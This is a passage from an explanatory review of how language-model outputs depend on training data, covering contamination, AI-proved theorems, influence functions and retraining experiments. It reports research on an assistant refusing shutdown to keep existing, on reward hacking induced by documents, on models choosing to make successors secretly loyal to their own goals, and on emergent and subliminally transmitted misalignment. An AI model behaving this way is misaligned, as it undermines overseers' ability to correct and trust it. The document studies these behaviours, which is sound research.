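plus a small term for sampling error. The distance is total variation distance. If it is one half, the right-hand side is already at least the largest possible loss, and the theorem excludes nothing. Nor does it predict failure at any distance, because it only puts an upper limit on how bad things can get. A model that learned the general rule would satisfy the inequality while making no errors at all.

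The argument is harder to apply to commercial models. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two existing models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on their artificial data and found similar trends. But they acknowledge that nobody outside the companies can measure how far a test question is from a large commercial model's training data. Without that measurement, someone can explain every failure by saying the question was too far from the data and every success by saying it was near enough. Researchers can use the explanation to make predictions only if they know the distance before the model answers.

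Researchers still disagree about chains of thought. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes what reasoning models do as "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. He thinks the intermediate text helps the model find something useful in what it has learned, and that the words may not matter much. His laboratory replaced correct intermediate steps with wrong or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that reasoning models are more accurate but doubts that the written steps reflect what happens inside them.

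In puzzle experiments by researchers at Apple, models' accuracy collapsed once the puzzles became complex enough. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that these results, some of the best-known negative ones, were wrong and came from a quirk in how companies trained models that are now obsolete. He says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The researchers Quanta interviewed, including the sceptics, agreed that failures in smaller open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones.

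Bubeck may be right about what current models can do, but that wouldn't settle how they do it. The evidence against taking a model's written steps literally is fairly good, and more correct answers don't rebut it. But unfaithful steps don't establish that the model retrieved its answer either, because it could compute an answer properly and write a misleading account of how it did so.

### Contamination

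Any test score may be too high because the questions or their answers were in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. GPT-3's developers checked for it by removing test questions that shared a sequence of 13 words with the training data and measuring accuracy again. Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J's accuracy varied with how often single numbers appeared in the training data, and they object that removing long matches doesn't correct for this. As with OLMoTrace, a search can also miss reworded copies, and a match doesn't prove that the model needed the text.

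It is safer to write questions whose answers can't have been in the data. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) does this with shift ciphers, applying different shifts to both English words and random strings. A program can generate new random strings for every test. If they are long enough, the corpus almost certainly doesn't contain the answers, though it may well contain explanations of the method. A good score would then be evidence against the copying claim but not against the origin claim.

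Unsolved problems provide another kind of protection. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem. In their summary of the results, the only system they report as scoring above zero is GPT-6 Astra, which solved two problems (3%).

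This protection ends when somebody publishes a solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page for the benchmark, warns that published solutions may enter the training data of later models. Soon afterwards, in October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, solving many of the benchmark's 68 problems at once. A later model that solves one of these problems may therefore be recalling a published proof, whereas an earlier model had to find its own.

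### Old solutions and new theorems

A problem can also look unsolved when it isn't. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions, and Weil deleted the post.

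Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them". This is a fair correction to the announcement, but a bit unfair to the mathematicians who had used the model. According to Scientific American, Mehtaab Sawhney had been using ChatGPT to check the literature, and he and Mark Sellke then used it to look for more lost solutions and found them. The episode isn't clear evidence of memorised training data, since ChatGPT can search the web and may have found the papers that way. It does show that a problem may be listed as open only because nobody has told the person who keeps the list that it was solved.

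In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a much better-known conjecture by finding a counterexample. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the counterexample within weeks, but another Quanta Magazine article calls the model's result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant area of mathematics. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt describes the model's result as the first an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

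Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* lists some of the ten further open problems that an OpenAI model had solved by August. One concerns "parallel repetition", or how the chance of winning a certain type of quantum game changes when the players must play many copies at once. Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on that subject as a graduate student. His response, *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), begins with "Wow" and describes a complicated mix of feelings.

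In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a version that Lean can check. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. According to the conjecture, unless P = NP, no efficient method can distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which almost none can. In Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, says that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

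For an obscure problem, there is a serious possibility that a proof already existed in a forgotten paper, as the events of 2025 showed. This is very hard to believe for the Unique Games Conjecture, because many specialists had spent years trying to prove or refute it, and a published proof would have changed their field. Experts who know the earlier attempts are also well placed to recognise a construction they have seen before.

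If nobody had a proof, the corpus didn't contain one, and the model can't have copied the whole of it. The copying claim is therefore false for these outputs. People sometimes infer from the origin claim that a language model can only reproduce what somebody has already written, and that is false too. The new proofs also show that the model isn't a Blockhead, the imaginary machine with a stored reply to everything, at least if the machine's makers can only store answers they know.

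Long, correct proofs also count against the idea that a model haphazardly stitches together its training text. A proof fails if one essential step fails. If a model wrote a proof with 1,000 essential steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the proof would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. Real models can check and revise their work, so this calculation doesn't describe how they write proofs. But text that merely resembles mathematics from one line to the next would very seldom amount to a correct proof. Either the steps are much more reliable than 99%, or something in the process finds and repairs the bad ones.

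Almost every long context in a new proof is missing from the corpus, so the statistical-match claim needs a fallback rule for such contexts. Its defenders would have to show that this rule makes the correct proof likely, not just say that proofs follow the statistics of mathematical writing.

The origin claim still holds in full, because the models learned from a great deal of human mathematics and there is no reason to think they could have proved anything without it. Parts of the proofs may also be copied, since every mathematician reuses standard lemmas and arguments. Scientific American reports that most of AI's help with Erdős problems had been literature search, but that in many cases models had combined existing theorems into new or improved solutions, often in conversation with mathematicians. François Charton of the company Axiom Math says in Physics World that language models have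 proved useful for finding similar problems and proofs in past literature.

A defender of the training-data explanation can say that the models recombine known methods. This is probably true of much of what they do, and of much of what mathematicians do, but it isn't much of a limitation unless the defender says which combinations are out of reach. The idea that settled Erdős's question was in one sense a known method from a distant area of mathematics, but for eighty years nobody had used it for that purpose. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" has the same problem. When Quanta asked him about the unit-distance result, he called this period "wondrous times", but he doesn't think the result refutes him. If retrieval can be approximate enough to produce that counterexample, the term needs a more exact definition before anyone can use it to predict a failure.

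It would be just as wrong to infer from a few famous theorems that a model can solve any problem it is given. People hear about the successes, but testing on a fixed set of problems also reveals the failures. GPT-6 Astra failed on 66 of the 68 problems in August's selection. Bloom, who chose the problems, told Physics World that AI "seems to do a lot better at certain types of maths than others".

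## Estimating which training documents influenced an output

A model that proves a new theorem has still learned from human mathematics, and we can ask which documents influenced the proof. OLMoTrace can find training documents that match an output, but it can't show whether the output depended on them. An influence function estimates how the probability of an output would change if one training document counted for slightly more or less in training. This makes the claim that an output came from the training data more specific, because it estimates how much a particular document mattered.

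Measuring the difference exactly would require removing the document, retraining the model and comparing the two models. Developers can seldom afford to pretrain a large model twice, and a corpus may contain hundreds of millions of documents, each of which would need its own training run. An influence function estimates the difference without retraining the model.

### The formula

The usual formula, as Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) present it in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, is

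influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the document. For each parameter, it gives how fast that loss would rise if the parameter increased. Training on the document moves the parameters in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus curves upwards as the parameters move away from their trained values. In directions where it curves sharply, a small movement worsens the model's predictions on other documents, so one extra document can't move the parameters far. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, therefore reduces the movement in those directions and increases it in flatter ones. Multiplying by ∇f, the gradient of the output's log-probability, converts the parameters' movement into a change in that log-probability.

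The formula follows from the training loss having zero slope at its lowest point. Giving the document a small extra weight ε adds ε∇L to the slope. If the parameters then shift by Δ, the slope changes by roughly HΔ, so the new lowest point is where HΔ + ε∇L = 0. Solving for Δ gives Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L, and multiplying by ∇f gives the change in the output's log-probability.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and increasing either by 1 raises the output's log-probability by 1. Document A pushes the first parameter up with a strength of 3, and document B pushes the second up with a strength of 1. Without H, A would look three times as influential as B. But if the curvature in H is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, A scores 0.3 and B scores 1, because moving the first parameter raises the loss on the rest of the corpus more.

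For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion billion entries. Grosse and colleagues therefore used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices. The method still needs a gradient for every document, and computing these for a whole corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining, so most studies search only a sample. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores the gradients in compressed form so that repeated searches take fewer resources, and applies this method to a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

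### Influence in small and large models

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, were the first to apply influence functions to large language models. They compared four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and in most experiments searched at least 10 million passages of training text.

In one example, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential passages had little in common with this reply beyond shared words. One was a news article about a governing coalition that "has no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer called Hal is sorry that the crew can't stay. The next was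 about a man close to death in a desert.

The same thing happened with a joke reply in which Justin Bieber, as prime minister of Canada, makes Nickelback the official government band. For the smallest model, the passage with the highest estimated influence was about Nickelback's Grammy nomination. Its score was 2.57, enough to make the reply about 13 times as probable. For the largest model, the top passage was a satire about Brexit on a Scottish island, with a score of 0.096.

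Larger models also showed more influence across languages. The researchers translated the shutdown conversation into Korean and Turkish and took the ten English passages that had most influenced the English version. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the study, these passages influenced the translations considerably more in larger models. Words shared between the passages and the translations can't explain much of this increase.

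Influence was concentrated, but spread across more than a handful of documents. The highest scores followed a power law, so very influential passages were rare, but much less rare than a bell curve would imply. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the output. Yet in the largest model, few passages scored above 0.1, and none scored above 1 for the eight outputs that the researchers plotted. A reply with a probability of one in a billion has a log-probability of about −21, so it would take about 200 passages with a score of 0.1 to account for it. This is good evidence against the claim that the model copied these outputs.

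Surprisingly, a passage had a significant influence only if the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the reply. For a prompt about the first president of the United States, a text that names George Washington before mentioning the office would have almost no influence. A model may therefore need to read a fact in the right order to use it.

The shutdown example is limited evidence about chatbots, because the reply came from a larger model that had also been through post-training, while the scores are for smaller, pretrained models. Grosse and colleagues say their results explain how a pretrained model could come to produce such a reply, but leave open why the finished assistant gave it. They also excluded passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, though they don't know whether such scores are errors. Excluding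 these passages could make influence seem to depend more on shared themes than it does. The exclusion is less likely to explain the difference between small and large models, since the researchers applied the same rule to both.

### Retrieved answers or learned procedures

If a model puts together answers it has read, the documents that contain those answers should be influential. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They sampled 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) from the pretraining data and ranked them by influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line between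 two points for both.

Ruis and colleagues asked the smaller model to calculate (7 − 4) × 7. The model wrote that 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21. If it had retrieved these steps, documents that contain them should be among the most influential. The researchers looked through the 500 most influential documents for each question, and counted an answer as found even if its steps were in separate documents.

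| Answer found in the top 500 documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |

They also checked whether the same documents influenced the answers to different questions, by correlating the scores of all 5 million documents for each pair of questions. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation, which makes sense because a document about Mount Everest doesn't help answer when a library opened. Many pairs of reasoning questions of the same type did show a correlation. For example, documents that helped with (7 − 4) × 7 also tended to help with similar calculations on other numbers. The correlations were strongest for questions about slopes in the larger model, and mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning.

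Many of the influential documents explained a method. For 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model, and all 20 in the larger one, the top 100 documents included one that gave the method in mathematics or code. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models answer reasoning questions by applying "procedural knowledge" from documents that do similar reasoning, rather than by retrieving the answers.

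The missing answers are weaker evidence for this than they appear in the table. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found steps of the answer elsewhere in the sample, so those documents were available but ranked low. For slopes and equations, they found only three steps, although their keyword search probably missed some. All of the larger model's reasoning questions were of these two types, so its 0% may be partly due to the sample containing few answers.

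Even for arithmetic, a model may have memorized an answer when the documents that state it rank low. If ten thousand documents state that 3 × 7 = 21, removing any one of them barely changes the output. A model that learned the fact early in training also has little left to learn from those documents, so their gradients are small by the end. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) suggests these small gradients as a reason why documents that state very common facts can get low scores.

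The correlations are better evidence, because memorizing "3 × 7 = 21" doesn't explain why documents about other numbers help. But the scores cover the whole written answer, and most of the tokens in the example are words, such as "let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses". A document could make this wording more likely without helping with any of the arithmetic. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that formatting seems to explain some of the correlation, though they attribute most of it to the procedure.

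They also consider the opposite conclusion, that the models retrieve steps from documents so rare that the sample missed them. They think this is unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, and they are surely right. This explanation would be harder to dismiss for more difficult problems, but they only used tasks on which the models were at least 80% accurate. Their estimates also left out the attention layers, which draw on earlier tokens, and the fine-tuning data, even though fine-tuned models wrote the answers.

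If the estimates are right, they show where the ability came from, but not whether the model follows the procedures in those documents or uses a shortcut that works for small numbers. They also make it hard to argue that the model just retrieved the answer from a few documents.

### Documents that support an answer and documents that contributed to it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "source". A corroborative source supports a model's answer, and a contributive source is a training document that influenced the model to give it. If a chatbot says that the Moon is 3,475 kilometres across, an astronomy page published after the model was trained can support the answer but can't have contributed to it. Users need a corroborative source to check an answer, while developers need to know the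 contributive sources to correct a wrong one.

Chang and colleagues compared passages that state a fact with passages that influence a model's answer about it. They searched the whole training corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model, which contained 365 million passages, using ordinary keyword search, ordinary search by similarity of meaning, and their own influence method, TrackStar. For each fact, they checked whether any of the top ten passages stated it. They then trained the finished model for one more step on each of these passages and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

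| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Similarity of meaning | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Ordinary search was better at finding passages that state a fact, and TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the model's prediction. The second comparison somewhat favours TrackStar, because its scores come from gradients of the finished model and the test is one more training step on that same model. A passage that taught the model the fact much earlier in training might have little effect in this test.

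The model correctly completed a sentence about where a man called Alemayehu Shumye died, giving "Addis Ababa". The passage ranked most influential was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have produced an Ethiopian city because the name is Ethiopian, without having any information about the man. The model also wrongly labeled the word "Présent" as English, and one of the influential passages was a web page that repeats "Sorry, this entry is only available in English". Some results were noise. For "Cadillac was formed in the city of Detroit", the top passage was about a gaming podcast.

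As models grew and trained for longer, the passages that TrackStar ranked highest more often stated the fact. But even for the largest model, the highest-ranked passages and the passages that stated the fact did not fully overlap.

Worledge and colleagues suggest treating an output as memorised only if a training document both matches it exactly and strongly influenced it. This tests the claim of copying better than a match alone does, provided that the influence estimate is accurate.

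### Whether the estimates match retraining

The derivation of the formula assumes that there is one best set of parameters and that training has reached it. Neither is true of large language models. Grosse and colleagues therefore treat their scores as estimates of how the output would change if someone adjusted the finished model to fit one document better while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they were. They checked their estimates against this adjustment, not against retraining. The scores could miss a document that influenced the output by changing what the model learned later in training.

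In later tests, reported in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blame errors in approximating H, training that may not have reached a minimum and, more fundamentally, the fact that changing a model's parameters need not change its behaviour correspondingly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites further studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of changing the data.

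In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model and compared its loss with the predicted loss, repeating this for many random subsets. When they fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter language model, existing methods, including EK-FAC, predicted the results no better than random guessing, while their own method achieved a rank correlation of 0.97. Their method works backwards through every step of the training run, so it doesn't need to assume that training reached a minimum. Explaining each output takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, which makes the method impractical for full-scale pretraining.

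This is a serious problem for the studies that used EK-FAC, but it doesn't refute them, because predicting the small effects of random removals may be harder than picking out the most influential documents. When Ruis and colleagues removed influential documents from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model and retrained it, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. Nobody has run such a check on the pretraining of models as large as the ones in these studies.

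Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same corpus give different models, which further complicates the estimates. *f-INE* (2025) found that shuffling the training data was enough to change the influence scores. The same example scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this variation by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so their estimates apply to one particular model.

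In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) ask instead how removing a document would change the whole range of models that training could produce. Suppose that every run on a corpus gives some answer a probability of 0.5, but that without one document half the runs give it 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Removing the document leaves the average unchanged but makes the probability depend on chance differences between runs. In a small experiment, they found a data point whose removal shifted the average modestly but sharply increased the spread. They also proved that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate how removing a document affects the result of a long training run, even when there is no single best set of parameters. This proof justifies the formula better than its original derivation did.

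The question of which documents led a model to produce an output can have two correct answers, because a document's influence in one training run can differ from its average influence across runs. Explaining why a particular chatbot gave an answer requires looking at the run that produced that chatbot, including the order of its data. A developer deciding what to leave out of the next corpus needs the average.

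In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether influential documents are relevant. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical construction or link the two halves of a fact. For the test items that only the model trained on the full data got right, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. To isolate the feature being tested, they scored each training sentence by how much more it influenced the right version of a test sentence than a wrong one.

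The results depended on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences were ones the researchers had removed. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, while a simple keyword search found the removed sentences perfectly. Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" also links a boy to a masculine pronoun.

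Facts were harder to trace. In models trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the most influential sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may have affected some of these figures. Removing the relevant sentences from the training data lowered accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia only from 20.5% to 17.3%, and the model trained without them got some facts right that the original model had got wrong. The researchers think this is because removing a fact can also remove a competing wrong answer. For example, a model that has not learned about Warsaw is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

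## Retraining models on changed data

An influence function only estimates how a model would differ if its training data were different. The most direct test of the origin claim is to change the data, train again and compare the two models, because this shows how the model behaves without the data in question.

The comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same. If researchers delete a million sentences and retrain on the rest, the new model may be worse just because it had less training text. Training also involves chance, so a small difference means little unless it appears in several runs. To limit computation, most experimenters use small models or change only the data for a later stage of training.

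### Learning a construction without examples

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they can also say "a beautiful five days". This is odd, because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested whether a model could learn this construction without seeing an example. They trained small transformers on a corpus of 100 million words. They then removed the 2,448 utterances, out of the corpus's 11.5 million, in which they found the construction. They trained new models on the remaining text, repeating some of it to keep the total number of tokens the same.

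The test used about 2,000 sentences that people had rated as acceptable and that weren't in the corpus. The model had to score each one higher than four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days", after an adjustment for word frequency. Guessing would succeed on all four comparisons 6.25% of the time. As a control, the researchers trained models on a corpus in which they had scrambled the construction into "five beautiful a days", which no English speaker says.

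| Form in the training data | Form tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a beautiful five days | a beautiful five days | 70% |
| neither | a beautiful five days | 47% |
| five beautiful a days | five beautiful a days | 37% |
| five beautiful a days | a beautiful five days | 43% |

The models learned the real construction better from no examples than they learned the scrambled one from over two thousand. Simple models that only count sequences of two or four words scored 0% on the real construction, even when trained on the full corpus. A few examples that the researchers failed to remove probably don't explain the 47% either, because the results hardly changed when they planted 300 scrambled examples in the corpus to imitate such a mistake.

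Misra and Mahowald also removed other material to find out what the models had learned from. In phrases like "a few days" and sentences like "five miles is a long way", several things also count as a single unit, and removing either type made the unseen construction less probable. Removing a larger amount of random text had less effect. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, even though they look most like the unseen construction.

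In this corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, which favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". Evening out these frequencies had one of the largest effects, so some of the models' success came from a simple preference for adjectives over numbers after "a" or "an".

Removing the corpus's 2,448 examples of this construction eliminated only 23 of the 64 percentage points by which the model beat guessing, so finding those examples in a search would not fully explain how the model learned it. A search of the reduced corpus for the construction would find nothing, even though relevant data remained, including sentences about miles. Finding those sentences took linguists with specific hypotheses, and for most behaviours nobody has such a good idea of where to look.

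### Texts about AI

The web contains many stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down. A model trained on these texts might learn that AIs behave this way, and then do the same when a developer tells it that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against what people want from the system.

Preliminary experiments suggest that descriptions alone can change a model's behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's tendency to reward hack (get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). The documents did not demonstrate reward hacking, but training on them could make it more or less common.

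In a larger test, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four models in *Alignment Pretraining*, each with 6.9 billion parameters and pretrained on about 500 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AI systems faced a difficult choice, acting badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers told each model that it was an AI and asked it to choose between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals.

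| Pretraining data | Bad choices, questions used to write the documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI acting badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI acting well | 9% | 6% |

The first column is fairly close to teaching to the test, since the researchers had generated thousands of documents for each of those questions. The second column is better evidence, and there the documents about good behaviour still had a very large effect, while those about bad behaviour had none. The filtered model's results suggest that ordinary text about AI does make bad choices more common, although a model that has read almost nothing about AI may also understand the questions differently. Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run for each model. They also acknowledge that picking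 one of two written options is a much simpler test than acting in a realistic situation.

All four models then went through the same post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about good behaviour. But the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour now did better than the ordinary one, which we would not expect if models simply came to behave like their training data. The researchers suggest that training on more examples of bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

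In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. OpenAI added the documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and then trained the model on mathematics, coding and similar tasks. On the original questions, documents about good behaviour still led to better choices than documents about bad behaviour, but the difference was smaller. In realistic conversations, both kinds of document led to scores at least as good as those without the documents. When the model had to carry out tasks as an agent, there was no significant difference on average. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document might make misalignment more salient to the model, but it has no good explanation for why the bad examples sometimes helped more.

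Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied how such documents interact with later training. In their invented setting, a model sends out trading ships and can either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. They trained one copy of a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and profit always led to the same choice. In test cases where the two conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

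The examples fitted both motives equally well, so the earlier documents determined which one the model acted on. This is good evidence for the origin claim, and it identifies the relevant data. However, when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that put profit ahead of the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A very small amount of later data can therefore determine whether a set of documents changes a model's behaviour, and asking the model about its values may not reveal the change.

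The best point in training to add such documents is also unclear. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them in the last tenth of training before post-training. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added first-person reflections on values to about 10% of pretraining documents, and found that starting at the beginning worked better than waiting for midtraining. The two experiments used different texts and tests, so both results could be right.

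### Narrow training with broad effects

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000. Each example was a request for Python code paired with an answer that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

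*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the controls for this result. The effect did not appear when the answers contained secure code, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause it. It also did not appear when the requests included an educational reason for the insecure code, so the same sort of flawed code could have different effects depending on the reason given for writing it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers in the same subjects did not become misaligned. Health advice caused some misalignment when a quarter of it was wrong, while code did so only when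 three quarters of it was insecure. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment that 6,000 examples of insecure code had caused.

Wang and colleagues explain this by what the model learned in pretraining. The corpus contains many kinds of speaker, including villains and people who give terrible advice as a joke, and a model learns to continue text by any of them. Some of these characters are much more likely than a helpful assistant to give terrible advice. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the loss by making the model write more like such a character, but the model then picks up the character's other behaviour too. The researchers found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that seem to correspond to such characters. Strengthening one of these patterns made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

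On this account, the fine-tuning data alone doesn't determine the result. A model that gives bad advice about cars but is otherwise helpful would fit the examples just as well as one that is generally malicious. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) cites work that produced such narrowly bad models by adding a penalty for changing the model's other predictions. Without the penalty, inductive bias and what the model learned in pretraining favour the generally malicious model.

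In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) object to talk of an evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they compared the model's internal activity on each test prompt with its activity on the fine-tuning prompts. The less similar the activity was, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. That figure uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the network layer that worked best, so single answers are harder to predict than it suggests. They also rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. On average, the code version of a dataset caused about half as much misalignment as the advice version. Models that had only been told to act evil showed no consistent relation between similarity and malice.

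These results count against the idea that fine-tuning completely switches the model to an evil character. But they don't rule out a weaker version, in which fine-tuning makes such a character more likely to appear in contexts that resemble the training examples. That version would also explain why the format matters.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested whether texts about villains also cause misalignment, as they might if pretraining supplies the characters. The researchers looked for web documents that strongly activated the patterns associated with misalignment, and found many about villains, manipulation and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts, laid out as answers to questions, mostly made the models incoherent, and at most 4.6% of responses were misaligned. The researchers then had another model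 write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Fine-tuning on these raised misalignment to as much as 10.8%, and the models stayed mostly coherent. In one model, the rate was 10.4% with these questions and answers and 4.0% with ones based on random documents, under the same conditions. The subject of the documents therefore mattered, but so did either the question-and-answer form or the use of a model to write the text, and the experiment can't separate those two.

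Examples within a single set of bad advice had unequal effects. Paulo and colleagues trained a model on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its test answers were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples, chosen either at random or using influence functions, and trained 12 new copies for each choice. Removing a random fifth changed almost nothing. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55%. This supports the earlier suggestion that influence functions can identify especially important examples even if they predict the effects of random removals poorly. The influence scores worked best on the model they came from, because the most influential examples differed between models.

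### Traits passed on through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers in a strict format. Then they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without telling it anything about owls. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it said "owl" much more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

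*Nature* published the work in April 2026. According to the Nature Asia press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on GPT-4.1 mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect also occurred when teachers wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers.

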